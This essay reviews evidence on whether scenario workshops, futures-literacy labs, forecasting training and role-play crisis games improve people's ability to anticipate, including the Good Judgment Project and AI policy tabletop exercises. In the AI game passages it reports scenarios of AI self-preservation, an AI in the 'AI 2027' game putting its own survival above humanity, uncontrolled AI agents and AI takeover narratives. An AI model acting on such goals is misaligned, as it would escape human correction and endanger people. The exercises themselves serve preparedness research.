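Poskitt, Waylen and Ainslie (2021), in *Applying pedagogical theories to understand learning in participatory scenario planning*, looked more closely at what participants learn and from whom. Between August 2015 and December 2016, they reviewed 30 published cases from environmental research, interviewed 16 practitioners and observed two workshops, one on food security in Tanzania and the other on hopeful futures for people and nature in southern Africa. They interviewed 13 participants from each workshop.

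Poskitt and colleagues found reports of learning in 23 of the 30 cases they took from the literature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the papers were by people who had helped run the exercises, and Poskitt and colleagues deliberately chose cases that were described in detail.

The interviews are more informative. All 13 participants from the southern African workshop said they had learned by talking to others there. One had thought of artificial intelligence as something like an alien takeover until another participant explained it. In the Tanzanian workshop, ten of the 13 said they had learned something, and six credited other participants. One, an academic, had learned from nutrition specialists, policymakers and campaigners. The difference between the workshops may be partly due to language, as many Tanzanian participants found it hard to explain in English how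 they had learned.

What each participant learns depends on who else is in the room. Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a smallholder who knows the rainfall in one village and a climate scientist who knows the global atmosphere. Both can learn from a scenario about changing rain, but they will learn different things. A written report could not easily replace this benefit, because participants can ask about whatever they don't understand. Most of this learning is still informing, in that people come away knowing more about food, climate or AI.

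Some participants described a change in how they thought. Nine of the 13 in the southern African workshop said it helped to be creative within a structure. They had used futures wheels to imagine small present-day projects becoming standard practice, and one group devised city infrastructure that changes shape to suit different needs. One participant said the structure pushed people beyond their normal thinking and caused a "genuine shift" in her understanding of what is possible.

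Poskitt and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The help is called scaffolding, and a good teacher gradually removes it as the learner improves. If this explanation is right, an impressive idea at a workshop shows only what participants can do with support, and a short workshop leaves little time to remove that support.

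### Evaluations of Futures Literacy Laboratories

Miller's laboratories are designed to develop the ability to anticipate, which other workshops may develop only by accident. In *Learning to use the future*, Rhisiart, Miller and Brooks (2014) examined what individuals learn from intensive scenario processes based on futures literacy. They conclude that these processes change people's ability to understand what the future is and how it influences what they see and do. They also think managers have to question their own mental models before a company can change its shared ones, so companies should choose scenario exercises designed to teach. This advice is sensible if managers keep what they learn and can use it on unfamiliar problems.

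*Learning Through the Looking Glass* (Richards, 2022) studied a laboratory on net-zero ports and shipping, held in Turku, Finland, in October 2019. Richards attended it, analysed transcripts of the group discussions and drew on participants' and facilitators' reflections. The results suggest that the laboratory led people to reconsider established assumptions and could start new lines of thinking. This depended on whether they were open to the process and felt safe enough to have their ideas challenged, and many of the critiques were hard to take. A minister attending with subordinates and journalists present may therefore get less from a laboratory than a student does.

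Richards describes most of the evidence for futures literacy as anecdotal and names only one earlier systematic evaluation, by Damhof and colleagues. Richards also argues in the thesis that nobody can know whether a particular participant would have reached the same conclusions without the laboratory. Researchers can still estimate the average effect on a group by randomly assigning some applicants to attend later.

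Evaluations by organisers tend to equate futures literacy with confidence. CIFS's *Futures Lab byStudents*, which describes a Danish futures institute's programme, reports that nearly half of the students strongly believed by the end that their choices can shape the future. CIFS regards this belief as one of the clearest signs of futures literacy. The share of students who felt hopeful rose from under half to a clear majority. Hope may well encourage students to act, and that alone could justify the programme. But an accurate view of some futures should make people less hopeful, and confidence is a poor indicator of good judgement, as the overconfident MBA students and business owners in earlier experiments showed.

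Researchers have more recently tried to standardise the measurement. Gutarra Romero, Valente Mercado and Sirgo (2025), in *Dynamic Capabilities*, point out that an earlier evaluation of a training course for futures literacy teachers relied on self-assessment. Everyone on that course had reported progress in at least one of its three aims, which were to see the future differently, to accept complexity and to take an active role. For a more objective measure, Gutarra Romero and colleagues wrote a 23-item questionnaire, had nine academic experts review it, and tried it on 256 students at a Mexican university.

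Their questions are self-assessments too. One asks students to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they can identify early signals of major changes in their profession. Answers to related questions tended to agree, but that doesn't show they were accurate, because a student who wrongly believes she is good at spotting trends will probably also believe she is good at spotting early signals. The statistics also did not fully support the theory behind the questionnaire, because the questions fell into three groups instead of the intended six.

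Gutarra Romero and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Toivonen and others that compared ways of teaching 373 students in Finland and Sweden. Two groups practised with futures wheels, one developed scenarios and one studied only theory. The students who had practised reached higher levels of futures literacy. This comparison is more useful than most because all four groups were learning about the future and only some practised. It supports the critics who say that people need to do something with a future instead of just hearing about it. But students who practised a method would probably also do better on an assessment that resembled it, so the strength of this evidence depends on how different the assessment was from the exercises.

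*Futures consciousness* research has similar gaps. *Learning Futures Consciousness* (2025), a review of work on how people learn it, found no systematic evaluation of learners' difficulties and little research on how teachers or learners' backgrounds affect the result. It calls on researchers to state clearly what an exercise was for, who took part and how long it lasted.

Researchers could get closer to measuring ability by giving participants a task. *Recognition and operationalization of Future-Scaffolding Skills* (2021) takes a step towards this by using a teaching module on climate change to try to define such skills in a form that researchers can recognise. The Mexican questionnaire would be easy to adapt. Instead of rating their ability to identify early signals, students could name three signals of change in a profession they had not studied and explain what each might lead to. People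 who know the profession could then mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. Armanto, Cuevas, Bodin and colleagues, and Poskitt and colleagues did not give their participants a task like this, so their results don't show whether anyone became better at anticipating change.

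## Can the skill of anticipating be taught, and does scenario training teach it?

A forecasting competition provided the closest thing to a randomised test of whether a lesson in anticipating lasts and transfers to new problems. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had five university-based groups compete to put accurate probabilities on world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Its designers included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose exercises on Canada had made experts less accurate. The project trained a random selection of its volunteers and scored everyone's forecasts for accuracy over the following months, whereas the farmers and students had rated themselves.

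### How the project scored a forecast

The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, she scores

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

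If it does not happen, she scores

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The project averaged each person's scores over the days a question was open, so a good early forecast counted for more than a good late one.

Forecasters do best under this rule if they report what they really believe. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time. A forecaster who says 70 percent will average 0.42. One who says 90 percent will average

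0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50,

which is no better than answering 50 percent every time.

A forecaster can improve her Brier score through better calibration or better resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution means giving different probabilities to events that turn out differently. If 30 percent of challengers win elections, a forecaster who gives every challenger a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she cannot tell the likely winners from the rest. The difference matters for training because an overconfident person can improve her calibration just by becoming more cautious.

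### What the two modules taught

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25.

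The scenario training in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, identify the main causes, consider the best and worst cases, and use decision trees. It warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. Chang and colleagues modelled the training on what intelligence agencies already taught their analysts.

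Probability training taught people to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and check how often the event had happened in it. They also learned to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extend trends over time. The module included warnings about overconfidence, ignoring base rates, and looking only for evidence that confirms what they already think.

Suppose the transport official has to estimate the chance that a tenth of the country's train drivers will be off sick on at least one day this winter. With scenario training, she would draw a tree of the ways it could happen, such as a bad flu season, a new virus or a pay dispute in which drivers call in sick, and check that the branches add up to 100 percent. With probability training, she would start by counting how many of the last 20 winters had such a day.

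### A small and uneven gain from scenario training

Over the first season, people with scenario training forecast better than people with no training (p < 0.001), and people with probability training did better still (p = 0.026 for the difference between the two kinds). If the groups were about equal in size, the published test statistics imply that scenario training improved people's scores by about 0.2 standard deviations and that probability training added another 0.14. Effects this small are hard to find. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, researchers need about

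2 × (2.80 / 0.2)² = 392

people in each group, which is far more than most evaluations of foresight workshops can recruit.

Average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month show where the gains were.

| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
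| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Across the nine comparisons with untrained forecasters, scenario training lowered the score by about 0.02 on average and probability training by about 0.05. Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week of a question, when it lowered the score by an average of 0.04. The benefit had almost disappeared by the middle weeks, and in the last week teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams. That reversal may be due to chance or result from people choosing which questions to answer. But it would make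 sense for the ability to imagine possibilities to help most when there is little news to go on.

Working in a team helped more than scenario training did. In the last week, untrained teams scored 0.09 better than untrained people working alone. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that training gave an advantage of about 10 percent, teams and prediction markets gave about the same, and better statistical methods for combining everyone's forecasts added 35 percent. An organisation that only wants good forecasts might therefore gain more from combining its officials' estimates well than from training each official.

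### Four years of training

Chang and colleagues followed the training through four seasons, using forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones every year, by 6 to 11 percent according to the paper's summary, although its table gives 12 percent for the second year. They were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each season, so the effect of a lesson of an hour or less lasted about nine months. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a questionnaire at the end of a workshop.

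Chang and colleagues found that the two modules worked about equally well in the first year, with gains of 11 percent from scenario training and 10 percent from probability training. Mellers and colleagues may have reached a different result because they counted different people. Their analysis included teams and kept nearly everyone. In the analysis by Chang and colleagues, the groups started with about 177 people on average, but only 113 with scenario training and 119 with probability training were kept, compared with 152 untrained people. If training put off the less committed volunteers, those who remained would have been unusually keen, making both kinds of training look better than they were.

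The project merged the two modules in its second year, so data from then on cannot show which was better. All the randomised evidence on scenario training by itself comes from the first season.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of the principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on reference classes were the most accurate, with an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.49 for untrained people's forecasts that included an explanation. Thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to scenario work, was not significantly linked to accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with an obvious reference class may be easier.

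The evidence that training helped newcomers is weaker. In the second, third and fourth years, trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10, 3 and 7 percent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Training may still have helped them, because the groups were so small that each comparison had at most a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

### Whether practice helped

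Chang and colleagues also credit practice, which they measured by the number of forecasts a person made per question. People who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate, even after allowing for training and cognitive ability. They conclude that in three of the four years training worked partly by encouraging practice, but their detailed results support this in only two.

Practice was not randomly assigned, and returning to a question is an unusual form of practice. Someone who updates a forecast in the tenth week has ten more weeks of news than she had at the start, and she may also be more diligent than other people. She still doesn't know whether her first forecast was right, so she has not yet received the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential.

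A better test of practice is to compare untrained people in their second or later season with untrained newcomers. In the second year, both groups averaged 0.39. In the third, the veterans averaged 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33, so the veterans did slightly worse. Forecasting dozens of real events in a season, with a score for each, apparently did not make people better at forecasting the next season's. This counts against the idea that practice and feedback are enough. It also makes the effect of training more interesting, since trained and untrained people received the same feedback but only the trained ones had a method to apply.

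### Learning to judge or learning to be cautious

Newer studies raise the question of whether forecasting courses mostly teach people to be less sure of themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time.

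Before answering the questions, a random selection of the officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others, on the version of the Brier score Friedman used, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). This is an improvement of about 6 percent, close to what an hour of training achieved in the Good Judgment Project's third year. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. Even the officials who did the reading would have scored better on average by answering 50 percent every time, which earns 0.250. The officials answered only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

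Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a clearer sign that a course can teach caution and little else. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one task, analysts gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. In the other, they said whether one city was larger than another and how confident they were. The analysts began overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the comparisons. After the course they were less confident in both, which improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the comparisons.

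The skill did not transfer between two very similar tasks. Analysts who improved more on one were no more likely to improve on the other, although both were about city populations and most analysts took the second test within five days of the course. If the analysts had become better at knowing what they knew, they should have become more confident in the comparisons, but they did not. There was no control group, but a general rise in confidence for other reasons is unlikely to explain this pattern.

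An experiment outside forecasting had a similar result. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practised with predictions from an AI system, and were then tested without it. Only those who had seen cautious probabilities became better calibrated. They gave fewer extreme answers but improved no more than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

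The Good Judgment Project's training seems to have done more than move people's forecasts closer to 50 percent. Mellers and colleagues found that in both years it improved calibration and also resolution, which is how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. Moving every forecast closer to 50 percent would not improve resolution. Mellers and colleagues did not report how much scenario training alone contributed to that improvement.

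### How far the result reaches

The project's training transferred across a wide range of subjects. A lesson on general principles improved people's forecasts of future oil prices, leadership changes and military clashes. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the training transferred far in subject matter but only a short distance in format, because forecasters answered every question with a probability on the same website. They could also reopen the modules whenever they wanted, so the project did not strictly test what they could do without help.

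The experiment provides little direct evidence about future narratives, because the scenario module taught people to create and check scenarios rather than giving them a finished story to absorb. The module's modest success fits the critics' view that people need to do something with the future. An organiser who shows ministers a film about a closed port cannot cite the experiment as evidence that the film will make them better at anticipating.

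The participants were not much like ministers either. All had volunteered, held at least a bachelor's degree and taken about two hours of psychological and political tests to join. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) later reported that participants who made many forecasts in both years scored about as well as MIT students on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers. Less able or less willing people might gain less from such a short lesson, or might have more to learn from it.

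### Is accuracy the right thing to measure?

Many futures researchers would reject the tournament as a test of anticipation. Riel Miller, for example, says that futures literacy is not about accurate prediction. The questions were open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, whereas scenario planners usually look ten or thirty years ahead. The forecasters also didn't have to work out what to ask. One question, posed on 8 November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Somebody else had already noticed that his position was in doubt, which a foresight team might consider the hardest part of the job.

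The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the real chance of a long port closure is 6 percent a year. A forecaster who says it will never happen scores, on average, only

2 × (0.06 − 0)² ≈ 0.007

worse than one who says 6 percent. Yet at that probability the rail link is worth building, since it pays for itself above 5 percent. Her error would barely affect her place in a tournament, but it would lead the ministry to the wrong decision.

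One question from the first season shows how good forecasting practice can fail on a surprise. It asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The trained teams may still have reasoned well, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. But a planner who had imagined a fight over illegal fishing could have been ready for it without thinking it likely.

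Defenders of forecasting can answer that scoring accuracy at least shows when a prediction was wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 percent, so an expert who uses the phrase never has to admit a mistake. Someone who claims to anticipate well over thirty years but cannot beat an untrained volunteer over three months should have to explain why.

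Evidence also suggests that the tournament measured a real skill. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. If political forecasts came true mainly by luck, as sceptics had argued, the best forecasters should soon have fallen back towards the average. People who did well on short questions also tended to do well on the longest ones, which weakens the objection that short questions reward a different ability, at least up to about fourteen months. Nobody has shown that this holds for thirty-year forecasts, and testing it would take decades.

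The dispute is easier to settle if we separate anticipatory capacity into generating possible futures, judging how likely they are, and acting on them. The tournament tested only the judging. A low Brier score is good evidence that someone can judge how likely a future is once she has been asked about it, but not that she would have thought of that future herself or known what to do about it.

Researchers could also score how people reason about distant futures without waiting for the outcome, but they would need to choose the scorer carefully. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the explanations written by the tournament's forecasters for sixty patterns of reasoning. People who rated these explanations strongly favoured long ones, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy.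 The language model's scores predicted accuracy better in that tournament, and they were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. But Karvetski and colleagues tested the scores only on questions with known answers, so applying them to an essay about the 2050s would mean assuming that the same habits of reasoning work over thirty years.

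## Does acting out a future teach more than reading about it?

The forecasting tournament tested how well people judge possible futures, but not how well they act on them. Tabletop exercises let participants practice acting on them, and governments now use these exercises to prepare senior officials for crises involving AI.

When the transport official reads about the closed port, she can agree with every decision in the story without making one herself. In a tabletop version, she might have twenty minutes to decide whether to move the cargo by rail, before anyone knows how long the closure will last. A colleague playing the head of the rail union might refuse the extra shifts, and she would have to deal with the resulting shortage in the next round. She gets feedback quickly, but it comes from the other players and the facilitator, so how much she learns from it depends on how realistic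 the game is.

Playing a role changes how people read the facts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment in which people learned which side's lawyer they would play in a dispute and then read identical material about it. The two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. An official might therefore learn more from playing a union leader than from playing a minister, whose point of view she already knows.

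Supporters of role-play claim that it predicts well what people will do and that it makes the players better at anticipating. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

### How well role-play predicts decisions

Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, compared ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose the outcome from a list of possible decisions. Some relied on their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, could apply their expertise. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, usually for an hour or less, and Green counted each group's decision as a forecast. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

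| Conflict | Guessing | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Deal between a manufacturer and a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's response to a harmful product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
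| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists beat the role-players only in the drug company case, where everyone in the role-play was a member of the company's board and nobody represented the consumers. Without that case, role-play was right 61 percent of the time on average and the game theorists 28 percent, which is no better than guessing. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) was a follow-up with eight conflicts. In it, role-play was right 62 percent of the time, game theorists 31 percent and students using their own judgement 32 percent.

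The benefit of acting out a conflict seems to come from the interaction between the players. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 postgraduates at a naval school and 103 younger students to forecast conflicts by imagining each party's point of view, without acting the conflicts out. Their forecasts were right 31 and 33 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

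The differences are large, but much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Green took 119 of his 158 role-play forecasts from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues. Participants also started with a fair description of a real conflict and a short list of possible outcomes. The experiments therefore suggest that role-play can predict how people will behave in a known situation, but not whether that situation will arise.

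Even a good method is often wrong in a single game. An organisation can run ten groups and take the most common result, but a player usually takes part in only one. If the method is 64 percent accurate, she has a 36 percent chance of acting out something that never happens, and a vivid experience may make that outcome seem more likely than it is.

### Correct forecasts that changed nobody's mind

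In the late 1990s, executives at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy acted out the parts of their competitors' managers to learn how those competitors would behave once the government had split up the state-owned generator. The executives ignored the results because these contradicted their beliefs about how the market should and would work. One of the company's general managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", as the company learned to its detriment.

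According to Armstrong's *Role Playing*, senior American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

In both cases the role-play produced a good forecast without improving the decision. The experiment on role thinking also suggests that if the insight comes from the interaction, a player working alone four months later may do little better than guess. Some of Armstrong's role-players gave their opinion on an unrelated conflict, which could have been a small test of transfer, but Green does not report their results separately.

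Long experience of real conflicts doesn't seem to teach this skill either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. A game might still teach people what years of experience do not, since players see the outcome within hours, but organisers who believe this need to provide evidence for it.

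### RAND's exercises for Cabinets and security councils

*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, for policymakers, business leaders and academics. RAND says the games help players refine their decision-making in a crisis, which is a claim about the players' abilities.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members over two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor openly released the weights of an equally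 capable model with few safeguards, so anyone could download and run it. The officials could no longer control the problem by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and struggled with the political consequences of acting against a company their own government had funded. Afterwards they wanted agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency and an independent way to evaluate AI models. These findings are useful to a government that has neither. RAND's summary reports what the officials discussed and recommended, but mentions no test of the officials before or after the exercise and no comparison group.

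*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an American series of four two-hour games with a similar format. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators traced it to AI agents that nobody controlled. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

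Note-takers recorded the issues the players argued over and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. At the end, the facilitator asked the players to look back on their first response. Doing so could teach them something, since many had wanted very different measures depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. But RAND's stated aim was to find out what the government needs in order to prepare, and it designed the notes for that purpose.

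RAND's format also lacks part of what role-play is supposed to add, because all the players are on the same side and no opposing team responds to their decisions. In the American games, the designers had written the second turn in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn did not affect it. Green's results may still apply to arguments within a Cabinet, because his steel company case also involved a committee with conflicting interests. They give less support to conclusions about how criminals or foreign governments would react.

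### What facilitators saw in 43 games

In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, players face real opponents. Researchers based mainly in Cambridge and Oxford developed the game. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its AI research without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

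*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. No team postponed the release of the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to cooperate. Teams often stole one another's AI models, and the victims tended to find out too late.

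The facilitators also thought that many players had become more willing to believe that AI could transform society, and more humble about plans that depended on other people's cooperation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as impressions formed during and just after the games. They said in 2025 that a separate study with surveys and interviews was under way.

They acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators who made the observations also helped design the game, wrote the paper and regularly compared notes. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups joined through word of mouth, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, so a sceptical minister might react differently.

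The players may also have portrayed their roles inaccurately. Most players were American or European, and they were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players who felt they had come to understand the Chinese government may have learned only how their Western colleagues imagine it.

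The facilitators are the only people whose thinking the paper follows over several years. Their game included a boom in AI products, but they had not specifically foreseen the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They say they were still able to revise their view of AI progress and redirect their work. This is a hint that playing helps people adapt to real events, but the facilitators were judging themselves, on the subject of their own game, and they studied AI for a living.

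### AI 2027 as a story and as a game

*AI 2027* is both a written narrative and a game, so it would suit a comparison between readers and players well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the narrative in 2025. In it, AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one disastrous for humanity, depending on what governments and other powerful groups choose.

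The game keeps the narrative's pace of AI progress but lets players look for other endings. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president and a chief of staff. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler had to work out how to act on that goal, whereas a reader could learn that an AI might have it without doing so.

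He says in his title that the game changed his thinking. This is one person's report, and before the game he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the game for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. For three hours they played the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers and campaigners. War risk and worries about food supplies repeatedly took priority over animal welfare. One player said the game had "updated my view" of how little time the movement had left to influence the future. Another noticed that the campaigners had come without a proper strategy.

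The second remark is closer to anticipation, because a leader who notices that she has no plan for a fast-changing world could then make one. Sentient Futures lists what players thought the movement should do, but not what any of them did afterwards. It also didn't compare the players with people who had only read a scenario, so nobody can tell whether three hours of play taught them more than three hours of reading and discussion would have.

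### Learning the designer's model of events

Players may mistake a designer's assumptions for their own discoveries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the games' results are not evidence for an assumption built into them. The teams' refusal to postpone a release is more informative because players could have chosen otherwise, though the rules defined what counted as winning for each team.

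The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they themselves expected, to persuade players that it might be faster than the players had thought. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to the designers' estimates. Players who believed the game were therefore probably better informed about what to expect from AI, but they would presumably have believed a slow version too. The game did not teach them how to estimate the pace of a technology themselves.

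Players can also learn false lessons from a game's length. One of the animal advocates concluded that the movement's normal strategies "lost all potency", but a campaign that takes ten years cannot succeed in a game of four short rounds. The advocate's conclusion is sound if AI changes the world within a few years, but the game was built on the assumption that it would.

Readers face the same risk, and the writer of a narrative controls even more, including the ending. But players may be less likely to question a conclusion they feel they reached through their own decisions.

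Organisers have several replies. Smith and colleagues argue that games are most useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, because the players' arguments help identify them. Sentient Futures says its results are a starting point for strategy, not a prediction. Players of Intelligence Rising can propose almost any action, and its designers want other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the lessons. If players reached the same conclusion in games with very different rules, that conclusion would be less likely to come from one designer.

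The best reply comes from a workshop on violet teaming, which combines looking for ways to misuse a technology with looking for ways to make it safe and useful. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) had small groups of experts consider AI tools for detecting disease outbreaks by acting first as government advisers choosing which tools to develop, then as attackers trying to misuse them, and finally as officials who had to deploy them safely.

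Many people had worried that such AI tools would help attackers design dangerous germs. The groups playing attackers found these tools not worth the effort for that purpose, and saw a greater danger in false alarms that could hide a real attack or destroy trust in the system. One group proposed telephoning the laboratory to confirm any alarming result. The organisers had left some details of the attackers' session open, and groups lost time debating what to focus on. But the organisers report that the most valuable ideas came when participants went beyond what the designers had imagined.

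Players do not have to absorb the designer's model passively. The workshop also had them propose something, attack it, then repair it, a sequence they could use again. Batalis and colleagues relied on their own observations and on discussions after each session. They did not test whether participants could later apply the sequence to another technology without a moderator.

### Who was measured, when, and against whom

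Published accounts of these exercises contain very little measurement of the players.

| Exercise | Before | During or straight after | Weeks or months later | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe | None reported | Themes and priorities from the discussion | None reported | None reported |
| RAND's four American games | None reported | Notes of the discussion, and players' review of their first response | None reported | None reported |
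| Intelligence Rising | None reported | Facilitators' impressions | Timing of the planned surveys and interviews not stated | None reported |
| *AI 2027* game | None reported | One player's account | None reported | None reported |
| Animal welfare version | None reported | Players' reflections | None reported | None reported |
| Violet teaming | None reported | Organisers' observations and group discussions | None reported | None reported |

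Participants often praise such events. After another AI crisis simulation, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one attendee called workshops like it "so valuable" as a starting point for thinking about future crises. He may be right, but students in Goodwin's experiment also gave high ratings to scenarios that had made their forecasts worse.

Exercises that rehearse a known job are easier to test. *The PANDEM-2 Simulation Exercise* (Houareau, Spieker and colleagues) describes one that trained staff at two European public health emergency centres to coordinate their response to a large pandemic. An organiser could test these staff with another outbreak a few months later. Success would show that they had learned to handle outbreaks, which may be all their employer wants, but it would be near transfer, to a problem similar to the one they practised.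 Testing RAND's broader claim about decision-making would require a less familiar problem.

*AI 2027* would allow a fairer test than most exercises. Researchers could randomly assign officials to spend the same number of hours playing the game, reading and discussing the narrative, or studying a factual briefing on AI. Four months later, each official would work alone on two problems, an AI crisis that differs from the one in the story and the illness among train drivers.

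The numbers are demanding but not impossible. Players at one table hear the same arguments and will give similar answers, so the 392 people per group needed to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in the forecasting tournament would not be enough. With 12 players at each table and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the study would need about

392 × (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 823

players, or 69 games. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take only about 11 games. RAND has already run hundreds.

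If the players did better than the readers on the AI crisis but no better on the drivers' illness, the game would have taught them more about AI than reading did, but no more about how to anticipate.

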